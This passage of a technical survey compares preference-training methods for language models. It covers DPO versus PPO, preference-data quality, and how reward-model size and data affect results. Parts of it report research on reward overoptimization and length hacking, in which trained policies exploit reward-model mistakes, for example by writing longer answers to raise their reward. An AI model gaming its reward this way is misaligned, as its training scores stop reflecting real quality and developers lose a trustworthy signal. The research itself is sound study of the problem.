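The ranking of the four components leaves out the starting model. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the initial model and the data both matter far more than the choice of algorithm. He is discussing the many variants of DPO, but the initial model could matter just as much when comparing DPO with PPO. A dataset that improves a weak model may not improve a stronger one, and a model that already solves maths problems step by step has less to gain from whatever PPO did for Tülu 2's reasoning.

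Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the work on Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from Meta's next generation. The section on the final models refers to "DPO performing better than PPO", but PPO has the higher average in the table of results. The sentence is probably a mistake, since PPO also leads on every dataset in the main comparison.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, was more cautious about applying the recipe to other models. He wrote that the overall scores of the Llama 2 models looked low next to those of Llama 3 models, and that early attempts to use PPO with other base models had been less successful than with Llama 2. The 0.7-point lead is therefore well documented for one 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, but the evidence for other models is much weaker.

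## Experiments on what makes preference data effective

The 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared differ in prompts, answers, judges and size at once, so ranking them can't show which of these differences made some datasets better. Their test on subsets of UltraFeedback suggested that label quality may matter more than answer quality, but it covered only that dataset. Researchers have since tried to vary the data more systematically, almost always with DPO or a close variant as the training algorithm.

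Four properties could explain why one preference dataset works better than another: label accuracy (the share of pairs in which the answer marked better really is better), the gap in quality between the two answers, the diversity of the prompts, and the number of pairs. Label accuracy and the gap are hard to separate because a developer who selects pairs with wide gaps also gets more accurate labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges mislabel about 38% of pairs whose rewards differ by 0.5 and about 5% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3.

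### Label accuracy

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) checked the labels of five public datasets with an independent reward model. On four of them, the reward model agreed with the label for only 70 to 80% of pairs. It agreed more often on the fifth, which contains only coding tasks, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot. A disagreement doesn't prove the label is wrong, since reward models also make mistakes and people disagree with one another.

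If wrong labels hold a model back, cleaning the data should help. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred answers, applied DPO, and compared the result with a model trained the same way on the original data. Their main measure is the average score a held-out reward model gives the trained model's answers.

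The best method uses six public reward models and removes a pair if more than half of them score the answer marked worse higher than the other. It raised the average reward from 6.00 to 7.29 on HH-RLHF, from 6.32 to 8.48 on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2 and from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. No other method raised the reward on all four datasets. Across the 13 methods and four datasets, cleaning raised the average reward in 22 cases and lowered it in 30.

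Swapping the labels of the suspect pairs worked less well than removing them, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it cut the average reward to 3.18. If reversed labels were the main fault, swapping should do at least as well as removal, because it keeps more data. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six models had rejected and found that many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions, or requests for product descriptions with no information about the products. Answers to such prompts tend to be generic or invented, and neither kind is worth imitating. The vote therefore seems to detect bad pairs more than wrong labels.

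The size of these effects is uncertain. A stricter rule removes a pair only if all six reward models disagree with the label, so majority voting also removes every pair that this rule does. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the stricter rule cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while the majority rule raised it to 8.48. It is hard to see why removing some bad pairs would lower the reward so much when removing more of them raises it, and large variation between training runs may partly explain this. The cleaned data was also used for supervised fine-tuning, so the gains can't all be attributed to preference training.

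Yeh and Li also asked GPT-4o to compare answers from models trained on the cleaned and original data. They counted ties as successes for the cleaned data, so two equally good models would score above 50%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, swapping labels by majority vote scored 55% on this measure even though it halved the average reward.

### The gap between the two answers

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested how the gap between a judge's scores for the two answers in a pair affects training. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the size of this gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each sample. Training on pairs with wider gaps gave a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and converged faster.

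Close pairs cause problems partly because of likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both answers. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the better answer by 10 and that of the worse answer by 20. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference in implicit reward grows from 0 to 1 and the pair's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, even though the better answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that the gradients are especially unstable when the two answers are nearly identical.

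Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it only raises the probability of the preferred answer. Pang and colleagues therefore trained with DPO on the wide-gap pairs, from widest to narrowest, and then fine-tuned on the preferred answers of the 7,387 pairs whose scores differed by less than half a point. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 14.4%, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO. A method that discards difficult pairs scored 8.9%, so pairs that don't help DPO can still be useful for supervised fine-tuning.

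However, the benefit depended on the cut-off and the benchmark. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1 point sent more pairs to supervised fine-tuning and lowered the win rate to 6.5%. A cut-off of 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, close to the SFT model's 3.7%. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult user questions, the combined method scored 16.6%, against 20.4% for ordinary DPO.

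Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, ran a larger experiment on how to choose the two answers in each preference pair. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had 30 open models answer each one, and built several datasets that differ only in which two answers they pair. They then trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on each dataset. The table gives the average gain over the SFT model in percentage points, first across four benchmarks (GSM8k, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2) and then without AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the gain of a separately trained reward model on RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward-model accuracy.

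| Pair chosen for each prompt | DPO policy, four benchmarks | DPO policy, without AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pair | +3.7 | +4.0 | +29.5 |
| Two random answers | +4.6 | +3.6 | +27.8 |
| Two answers predicted to be strong (DTS) | +2.3 | +1.9 | +22.4 |
| Judge's best and worst of 30 | +11.1 | +5.2 | +31.8 |
| Predicted strong and predicted weak (DRTS) | +12.7 | +8.3 | +31.2 |
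| Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +7.7 | +10.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between DTS and DRTS. Both draw two sets of plausible reward estimates for the 30 answers. DTS takes the highest-scoring answer from each draw, so it usually pairs two good answers. DRTS instead takes the lowest-scoring answer from the second draw. This change raised the gain from 2.3 to 12.7 points. DTS did worse than picking answers at random.

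AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates the difference because the SFT model scores only 8.3% on it, which leaves a lot of room to improve. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS still gains more than twice as much as random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points as noise, and the advantage over random pairs is well above that.

These results bear on the delta learning hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. As Melikidze and colleagues summarize it, the relative difference between the two answers matters more than their absolute quality. Geng and colleagues' recipe, DeltaQwen, always pairs an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model of the same family. It assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it needs no judge. DeltaQwen had the highest four-benchmark average of any method tested.

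The evidence only partly supports the hypothesis. It supports the claim that two good answers make a poor training pair, and it agrees with Ivison and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback subsets. But DRTS and DeltaQwen both use strong preferred answers, so the experiment shows only that a weak rejected answer is useful when paired with a strong preferred one. Testing whether absolute quality matters would require pairs of weak and still weaker answers with the same quality gap. A wide gap also makes the labels more accurate, which Melikidze and colleagues say is probably why wide gaps help.

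### Which prompts the dataset contains

Some prompts leave little room for one answer to be better than another. Asked whether it is an AI assistant, a model gives almost the same reply every time. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this by sampling five answers to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and computing the predicted preference for every pair. Preference variance is the variance of these predictions:

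$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i,\,y_j}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

A prompt's variance is 0 when all its answers are equally good and can't exceed 0.25. When the variance is calculated from the policy's own implicit rewards, Guo and colleagues prove that the prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, this limit is about 4.6 times smaller. The proof explains why low-variance prompts teach the model little, but it doesn't guarantee that high-variance prompts teach it anything useful.

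Guo and colleagues then trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. For Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 36.2%, 34.9% and 34.8%. On Chatbot Arena prompts they were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. The high-variance half also came first in both comparisons with a Mistral model, beating the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. A benchmark of 805 questions has a sampling error of nearly two points at these win rates, so several of the differences could be chance, but their consistent direction is some evidence that training on high-variance prompts helps.

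This is only partly evidence about prompts, because the reward model in these runs picked the best and worst of the sampled answers as the training pair. High-variance prompts would therefore also tend to have wide gaps between their answers. Guo and colleagues compared their rule with simply choosing the prompts with the largest gap and found it better in all six tests, by 1.1 points on average. So the gap probably explains much of the benefit of variance, but not all of it.

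Djuhera and colleagues have better evidence that the mixture of tasks matters. They trained eight SFT models with DPO on each of their five datasets, kept the training settings fixed, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, the broad mixture of about 272,000 pairs that the Allen Institute for AI made for its Tülu 3 models, had the highest average for all eight models. Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only coding tasks, raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's score on the HumanEval coding test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The model's overall average rose only from 50.1 to 50.2.

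Djuhera and colleagues then built their own mixture, UltraMix. They first combined the five datasets and kept only pairs with a good prompt and a preferred answer that the reward model scored fairly high and above the rejected one. This left 170,000 pairs. Next, they added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, and finally 3,000 pairs meant to improve instruction following, some with prompts of only average quality.

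Filtering by quality and labels alone had little effect. The filtered set of 170,000 pairs beat TuluDPO by an average of 0.2 points over the eight models and scored below it on two of them. Adding 20,000 pairs raised the average lead to 1.6 points, and the mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models. TuluDPO's own average gain over the SFT models was 3.1 points. The larger gain from the added pairs suggests that the filter had removed useful kinds of task along with the bad pairs.

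However, Djuhera and colleagues added maths, coding and instruction-following pairs because the first version had scored low on those tasks in the same benchmarks. Some of the 1.6-point lead may therefore come from tuning to the tests, and the lead might be smaller on new benchmarks.

### The number of pairs

In several experiments, a small, well-chosen dataset matched a much larger one. Melikidze and colleagues report that 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS trained a better DPO policy than 60,000 random pairs. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's original pairs for only the 10% of prompts with the highest variance. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 34.3%, compared with 32.5% after training on all the pairs and 24.8% before this training. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but they come from GPT-4.

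One cleaning method that Yeh and Li tested keeps only the 6,000 most complex prompts in each dataset. Under DPO, this raised the average reward by 0.7 points on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF and changed it by about 0.1 or less on the other two datasets.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, compared their selected data with a random subset of the same size to test whether the selection itself made a difference. Their model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model rated every answer for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth looked for errors and could deduct a small penalty. Yao and colleagues kept an answer only if its three scores were close together and were either all at least 7 out of 10, making it a good example, or all at most 4, making it a bad one. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 answers passed.

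The experiment used KTO, a DPO variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10, training on the filtered data raised the model's score from 7.41 to 7.50, while training on the same number of randomly chosen answers lowered it to 7.10. On IFEval, the model scored 52.7% before KTO training, 52.8% after training on the random subset and 57.3% after training on the filtered data. The filtered and random sets covered about the same range of topics, so the advantage most likely comes from clearer labels and a wider separation between good and bad answers.

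Less strict filters kept more data and gave worse results. Training on all 54,236 answers gave an MT-Bench score of 7.05. Filtering with one evaluator kept 12,847 answers and gave 7.12, and with two it kept 5,203 and gave 7.22. Three evaluators without the error check kept 2,043 and gave 7.24. Adding the error check removed only 172 more answers and raised the score to 7.50, a larger gain than all the earlier filtering produced. This is surprising because the check applies a penalty of at most 0.15 on a 10-point scale. The four training runs behind each score repeat only the training, so the selection would also need to be repeated to show whether the result holds.

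The gain also depends on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 7.80 on MT-Bench after the same procedure, slightly below its original 7.85. Yao and colleagues' other preference-trained versions scored lower still, so the filtered data reduced the loss but produced no gain.

Dataset size still matters in some settings. In Yao and colleagues' tests, results got worse again when the filter kept only about 1% of the answers. Reward models appear to need more data than DPO policies. Melikidze and colleagues needed about 40,000 selected pairs to train a reward model that matched one trained on the full dataset, and random pairs did relatively well. They conclude that diversity matters more than a wide gap when training a reward model.

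### Whether better data stay better under another algorithm

Yeh and Li repeated their experiment with eight algorithms that learn directly from labelled answers. The table gives the change in average reward, calculated from the published scores, when majority voting removes the suspect pairs. A positive number means the cleaned dataset gave a higher average reward.

| Algorithm | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
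|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| IPO | +0.93 | +0.29 | +2.40 | +0.18 |
| rDPO | +1.15 | +0.13 | +1.14 | +0.34 |
| SLiC | +1.29 | +0.20 | +1.19 | +0.24 |
| AOT | +1.31 | +0.15 | +1.52 | +0.39 |
| CPO | +0.89 | +0.34 | +0.88 | −2.62 |
| KTO | +0.36 | +0.03 | −0.46 | +0.07 |
| ORPO | +0.31 | +2.47 | +0.29 | +0.22 |

Cleaning helped in 30 of the 32 cases, but the size of the effect varied. On PKU-SafeRLHF the change ranges from a gain of 2.40 with IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, to a loss of 0.46 with KTO. The two most extreme values may be unreliable. ORPO's gain on UltraFeedback is about seven times as large as any other algorithm's, and CPO's loss on HelpSteer2 conflicts with GPT-4o's judgments, in which the cleaned-data model won or tied 70.5% of comparisons.

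Which of two cleaning methods works better depends more on the algorithm. Majority voting beat selecting complex prompts on all four datasets under DPO, but selecting complex prompts was better on three of the four under KTO. Yeh and Li suggest that KTO is more tolerant of wrong labels and so benefits less from removing them. This is plausible, but they extend the explanation to rDPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, where the results are evenly split, with each method having the higher average reward on two datasets.

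By the same scores, cleaning a dataset and switching between DPO variants have effects of roughly similar size. On the uncleaned data, two of the eight algorithms differ by 0.67 points of average reward, averaged over all pairs and the four datasets. Cleaning by majority voting raises or lowers the reward by 0.80 points on average. This doesn't contradict the fourfold advantage of data in Ivison and colleagues' scores, because replacing a dataset is a larger change than cleaning one. But the advantage depends on what counts as a change of data.

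Yao and colleagues found that better data can reverse the ranking of the algorithms. They compared their filtered answers with conventional training sets of 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 single answers for KTO. They tested DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, the last two of which do not use a reference model. The pairwise algorithms need a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, so they had only 742 filtered pairs to train on.

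| Algorithm | MT-Bench, conventional data | MT-Bench, filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.08 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 7.23 | 7.38 |
| KTO | 7.25 | 7.50 |
| ORPO | 7.42 | 7.32 |

With the filtered data, ORPO went from the best of the four algorithms to the worst. The other three improved by 0.15 to 0.27 points, and the difference between the best and worst algorithm fell from 0.34 to 0.18. The filtered answers also came from the model being trained, unlike the unfiltered ones, so filtering alone may not explain ORPO's drop in rank.

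The clearest case of a dataset that suits one algorithm is DeltaQwen, which Melikidze and colleagues found gave the highest average under DPO but did much worse under IPO and SimPO. Random pairs did much better under IPO and SimPO than under DPO, though only with large datasets. DRTS stayed among the best methods under all three algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's drop to its lack of variety, since every pair contrasts the same two Qwen models, and think IPO and SimPO are more prone than DPO to learning the peculiarities of such a narrow dataset.

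All these policies were trained on labelled answers with DPO-type losses, so the results show that data matter a great deal for that kind of training. They don't show that data matter more than the choice between DPO and PPO, because that choice was not varied in any of these comparisons. DeltaQwen gives a reason to doubt that dataset rankings made with DPO always hold for PPO. PPO learns through a reward model, and a reward model trained on DeltaQwen's pairs gained 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, against 27.8 for one trained on random pairs. Ivison and colleagues' five datasets ranked in the same order under both algorithms, but none of them was built from only two models. Ivison and colleagues also found that RewardBench accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy, so only a PPO run on DeltaQwen's data would settle whether the best dataset for DPO is a bad one for PPO.

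## Experiments with larger and better-trained reward models

Under PPO, preference data influence the policy only through the reward model, so a weak reward model could limit the benefit of good data. Ivison and colleagues' larger reward models raised the policy's average score by at most 0.6 points. Other experiments have covered a wider range of reward model sizes and training data, and some found much larger effects. The effect depends on the task, the length of training, the strength of the policy and the KL penalty.

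### Overoptimization against a known reward

A policy that trains for long enough against a reward model starts to exploit the model's mistakes. The reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring it requires judging real quality at every stage of training, which would be very expensive to do with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. Their "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked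 the gold score.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. Choosing from 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy scored this sentence 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score is −0.34. Choosing from 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are therefore erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages.

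Averaged over many prompts, the gold score first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N formula, chosen using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

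Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A graph in the paper's appendix labels $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For PPO, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and its height is $be^{a/b-1}$.

Under PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every reward-model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The table shows what this implies, using illustrative values of $a = 1$ for both models, $b = 0.5$ for a small reward model and $b = 0.4$ for a larger one. Rewards are in standard deviations of the gold score, with the starting policy at 0.

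| KL divergence from the starting policy | Gold reward, small reward model ($b = 0.5$) | Gold reward, larger reward model ($b = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

The two reward models are equally good at a KL divergence of 1. The larger one is 0.27 ahead at the smaller one's peak and 0.67 ahead at its own peak. With the smaller reward model, the policy loses its whole gain by a KL divergence of 55. An experiment that stops early would therefore find no effect of reward-model size, even though longer training would show a large one.

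Best-of-N produces much less KL divergence than PPO. Choosing the best of $N$ answers gives a divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for the best-of-16 test that Ivison and colleagues used and about 10 for 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues therefore warn that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. At equal proxy scores the two methods look more alike, and PPO reaches a slightly higher gold score before that score declines.

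The gold model stands in for human judgment, so its mistakes count as correct, and the results leave out errors from labels that don't reflect what people want. The proxies are also much smaller than today's reward models, so the shape of the curves is more informative than their exact position.

Policies trained without an explicit reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The PPO formula fit the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

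### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster. New data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 (guessing gives 0.693), four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

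This suggests that size and data could substitute for each other. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss, but they found only weak evidence for this.

They had no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the true rewards of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, and it carries no information about any others. The best possible use of the data is therefore to pick the best of those $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows very slowly. A limit $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain separately.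 If every answer in the dataset is a possible answer to the prompt, the two limits combine to give

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2M)\}}$$

Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 37%. The formula also implies that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 in $K$.

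Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. With noise-free labels, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in that reward. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. On the fitted curve, doubling the data from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons brings about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. The reward grew similarly slowly when noise reversed a third of the labels.

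They didn't train any policies, so their results cover only reward models used with best-of-N and a related reweighting method. The 300,000 comparisons came from only 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs each, and a wider choice of prompts might have helped more. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using a training set of 11,000 maths questions. For the same amount of data, a reward model did better in best-of-N tests when it was trained on more questions with fewer solutions to each.

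### Reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters

Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, also trained policies. Their SFT model was based on GLM4-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. They trained two reward models, with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same data, which combined ordinary preference pairs with maths and coding answers marked right or wrong.

They used PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a related algorithm that needs no value model. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and rates each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks: MATH and GSM8K (maths), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (coding) and MMLU. The SFT model scores 50.7.

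| Reward model | PPO, 4 answers per prompt | GRPO, 4 answers per prompt | PPO, 16 answers per prompt | GRPO, 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Averaged over the four columns, training with the 9B reward model improves the policy by 1.9 points over the SFT model, and training with the 32B one improves it by 3.0. The larger reward model helped in all four comparisons. PPO and GRPO differ by less than 0.1 points on average. These results don't cover DPO, but they suggest that the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm matters less than the reward model.

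The larger reward model's advantage is about 1.4 points with four answers per prompt and 0.7 with sixteen, so sampling more answers may partly make up for a weaker reward model. The advantage comes entirely from reasoning and coding. Without MMLU, the policy gains an average of 2.4 points over the SFT model with the 9B reward model and 3.8 with the 32B one. Neither reward model improved the policy's average score on MMLU, which agrees with Ivison and colleagues' finding that preference training does little for factual knowledge.

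Hou and colleagues also tested general chat with AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The smaller reward model produced clearly better policies on this benchmark. They suggest that the larger one overfitted the noise in the preference data. This is plausible because chat answers lack the definite labels that maths answers have, but they didn't test it.

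Best-of-N selection with the same reward models improved reasoning scores much more than policy training did. Part of the difference arises because best-of-N gets N attempts at every test question, while a trained policy gets only one. The policy has to learn from the training prompts to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer the reward model would pick from many, and then do the same on new questions.

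Policy training is also more vulnerable to the reward model's mistakes because the policy can learn to exploit them. Hou and colleagues blame inaccurate rewards, shortcomings in current policy training, or both, but their experiment can't separate the two. Best-of-N results are therefore a better estimate of what a reward model could contribute than of what it will.

### Length hacking and the 72-billion-parameter reward model

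A year later, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA found clearer benefits from larger reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, they trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 82,000 preference pairs. The pairs came from two human-annotated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from a set in which a strong model had answered a slightly different question from the one asked. The researchers used each reward model, with the same GRPO recipe, to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, which had already gone through reinforcement learning on maths and code.

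The policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest on Arena-Hard with style control, a correction that reduces the influence of length and formatting on the judge's verdict. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much higher without style control than with it because, as the training records show, it had raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The score without style control therefore makes the 7B reward model look considerably better than it is.

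This may also bear on Hou and colleagues' AlignBench result. If the smaller reward model encouraged longer answers and the judge favoured them, the smaller model would appear better. They didn't report a style-controlled score, so their data can't show whether this happened.

The effect on other tasks was smaller. On AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 questions, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3% higher than the one trained with the 7B model, or about one extra question. The training prompts excluded maths, so any improvement must have carried over from general chat. Coding scores were within 1% of each other. Ivison and colleagues also found that reward-model size had its clearest effect on maths.

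Even a large reward model can lower scores on tasks it judges poorly. Wang and colleagues trained their main models with the 72B reward model, which raised Arena-Hard scores by 18 to 20 points over the SFT models but lowered IFEval scores by 12 to 21 points. They attribute the IFEval drop partly to the reward model favouring qualities that people like but that conflict with strict instructions, such as a word limit. In early experiments, leaving maths prompts in the training set also lowered AIME 2025 scores by 2%, because the reward model judged maths less reliably than a program that checks the answer.

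More preference data did not improve the 72B reward model. Wang and colleagues tried starting from a version that other researchers had already trained on 15 million preference pairs. The pretrained version led early in training, but the ordinary 72B model overtook it and finished at 95.2 on RewardBench, compared with 94.1 for the pretrained version. Wang and colleagues didn't report using the pretrained version to train a policy, so the comparison covers only reward model accuracy.

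### Judges larger than the policy

The reward models discussed so far give each answer a number. A generative reward model, or judge, instead reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used the judges' verdicts as labels for online DPO, training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories. They evaluated the results with a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories.

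Raychev and colleagues rated every policy on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses in paired comparisons into points. A policy with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. The table gives the ratings of 4-billion-parameter policies, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints. "Answer-only" judges give just a verdict, while "thinking" judges reason before giving one.

| Judge | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
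|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

The policy trained with a 4B answer-only judge was rated 1467. Increasing the judge to 14B, more than three times the size of the policy, added 163 points, which corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons between the two policies. The thinking judges also improved with size overall, but the 14B one was slightly worse than the 8B one. Across all the runs, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy with a gain of about 176.

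These gains depend on the gold judge, which belongs to the same model family as the policies and the other judges. Its preferences might also differ from people's on stories unlike those on Reddit. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak rating began with the same line. Few readers would call such repetition good creative writing, yet the gold judge rated these stories far above the policy's earlier ones.

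Raychev and colleagues used a separate 235-billion-parameter judge to compare policies trained with answer-only judges and policies trained with thinking judges. It preferred the answer-only policies in about half of the comparisons (42 of 80). They didn't use this judge to check the effect of judge size, so the evidence for larger judges comes only from the gold judge.

The experiment still helps explain the DPO–PPO gap. Online DPO can benefit from a larger reward model, unlike ordinary DPO. Any method that scores fresh answers can therefore get this benefit, even without PPO's update rule.

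### Reward models trained on better data

Two reward models of similar size can differ more from each other than a small model does from a large one. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for code and compared it with two public models, the general-purpose SkyworkRM (8 billion parameters) and the coding model AceCodeRM (7 billion).

To collect training data, Zhu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems, using test cases to reward correct programs. They saved the programs the policy wrote during training and paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one. The pairs therefore had reliable labels and covered the range of quality that a policy goes through as it learns. The researchers also added pairs in which the worse answer was a solution to a different problem.

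They then trained new policies with GRPO on the same problems, using each reward model in turn. The table gives the average score on four coding benchmarks. The row for test cases gives the score when a program, not a reward model, checks each answer.

| Source of reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2 | 38.2 |
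| Test cases | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

For the 8B policy, the gain ranged from 4.4 points with SkyworkRM to 13.6 with CodeScaler. The coding model also beat the general-purpose one by 3.9 points, although it is slightly smaller. Its advantage over the test cases is more surprising, since its training labels came from the tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a graded score gives the policy more information than a pass or fail does.

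Zhu and colleagues credit CodeScaler's lead over the other reward models partly to its data and partly to how they handled invalid programs. They discarded programs with syntax errors before scoring and adjusted the scores so that an invalid program always received the lowest reward. The table therefore can't be used to measure the effect of the data alone.

The results help explain why reward-model size made almost no difference to coding in Wang and colleagues' experiment. They trained their reward models on general preference data and excluded competitive-programming prompts from training. A larger model can make better use of its training data, but it can't learn things about correct programs that the data don't contain.

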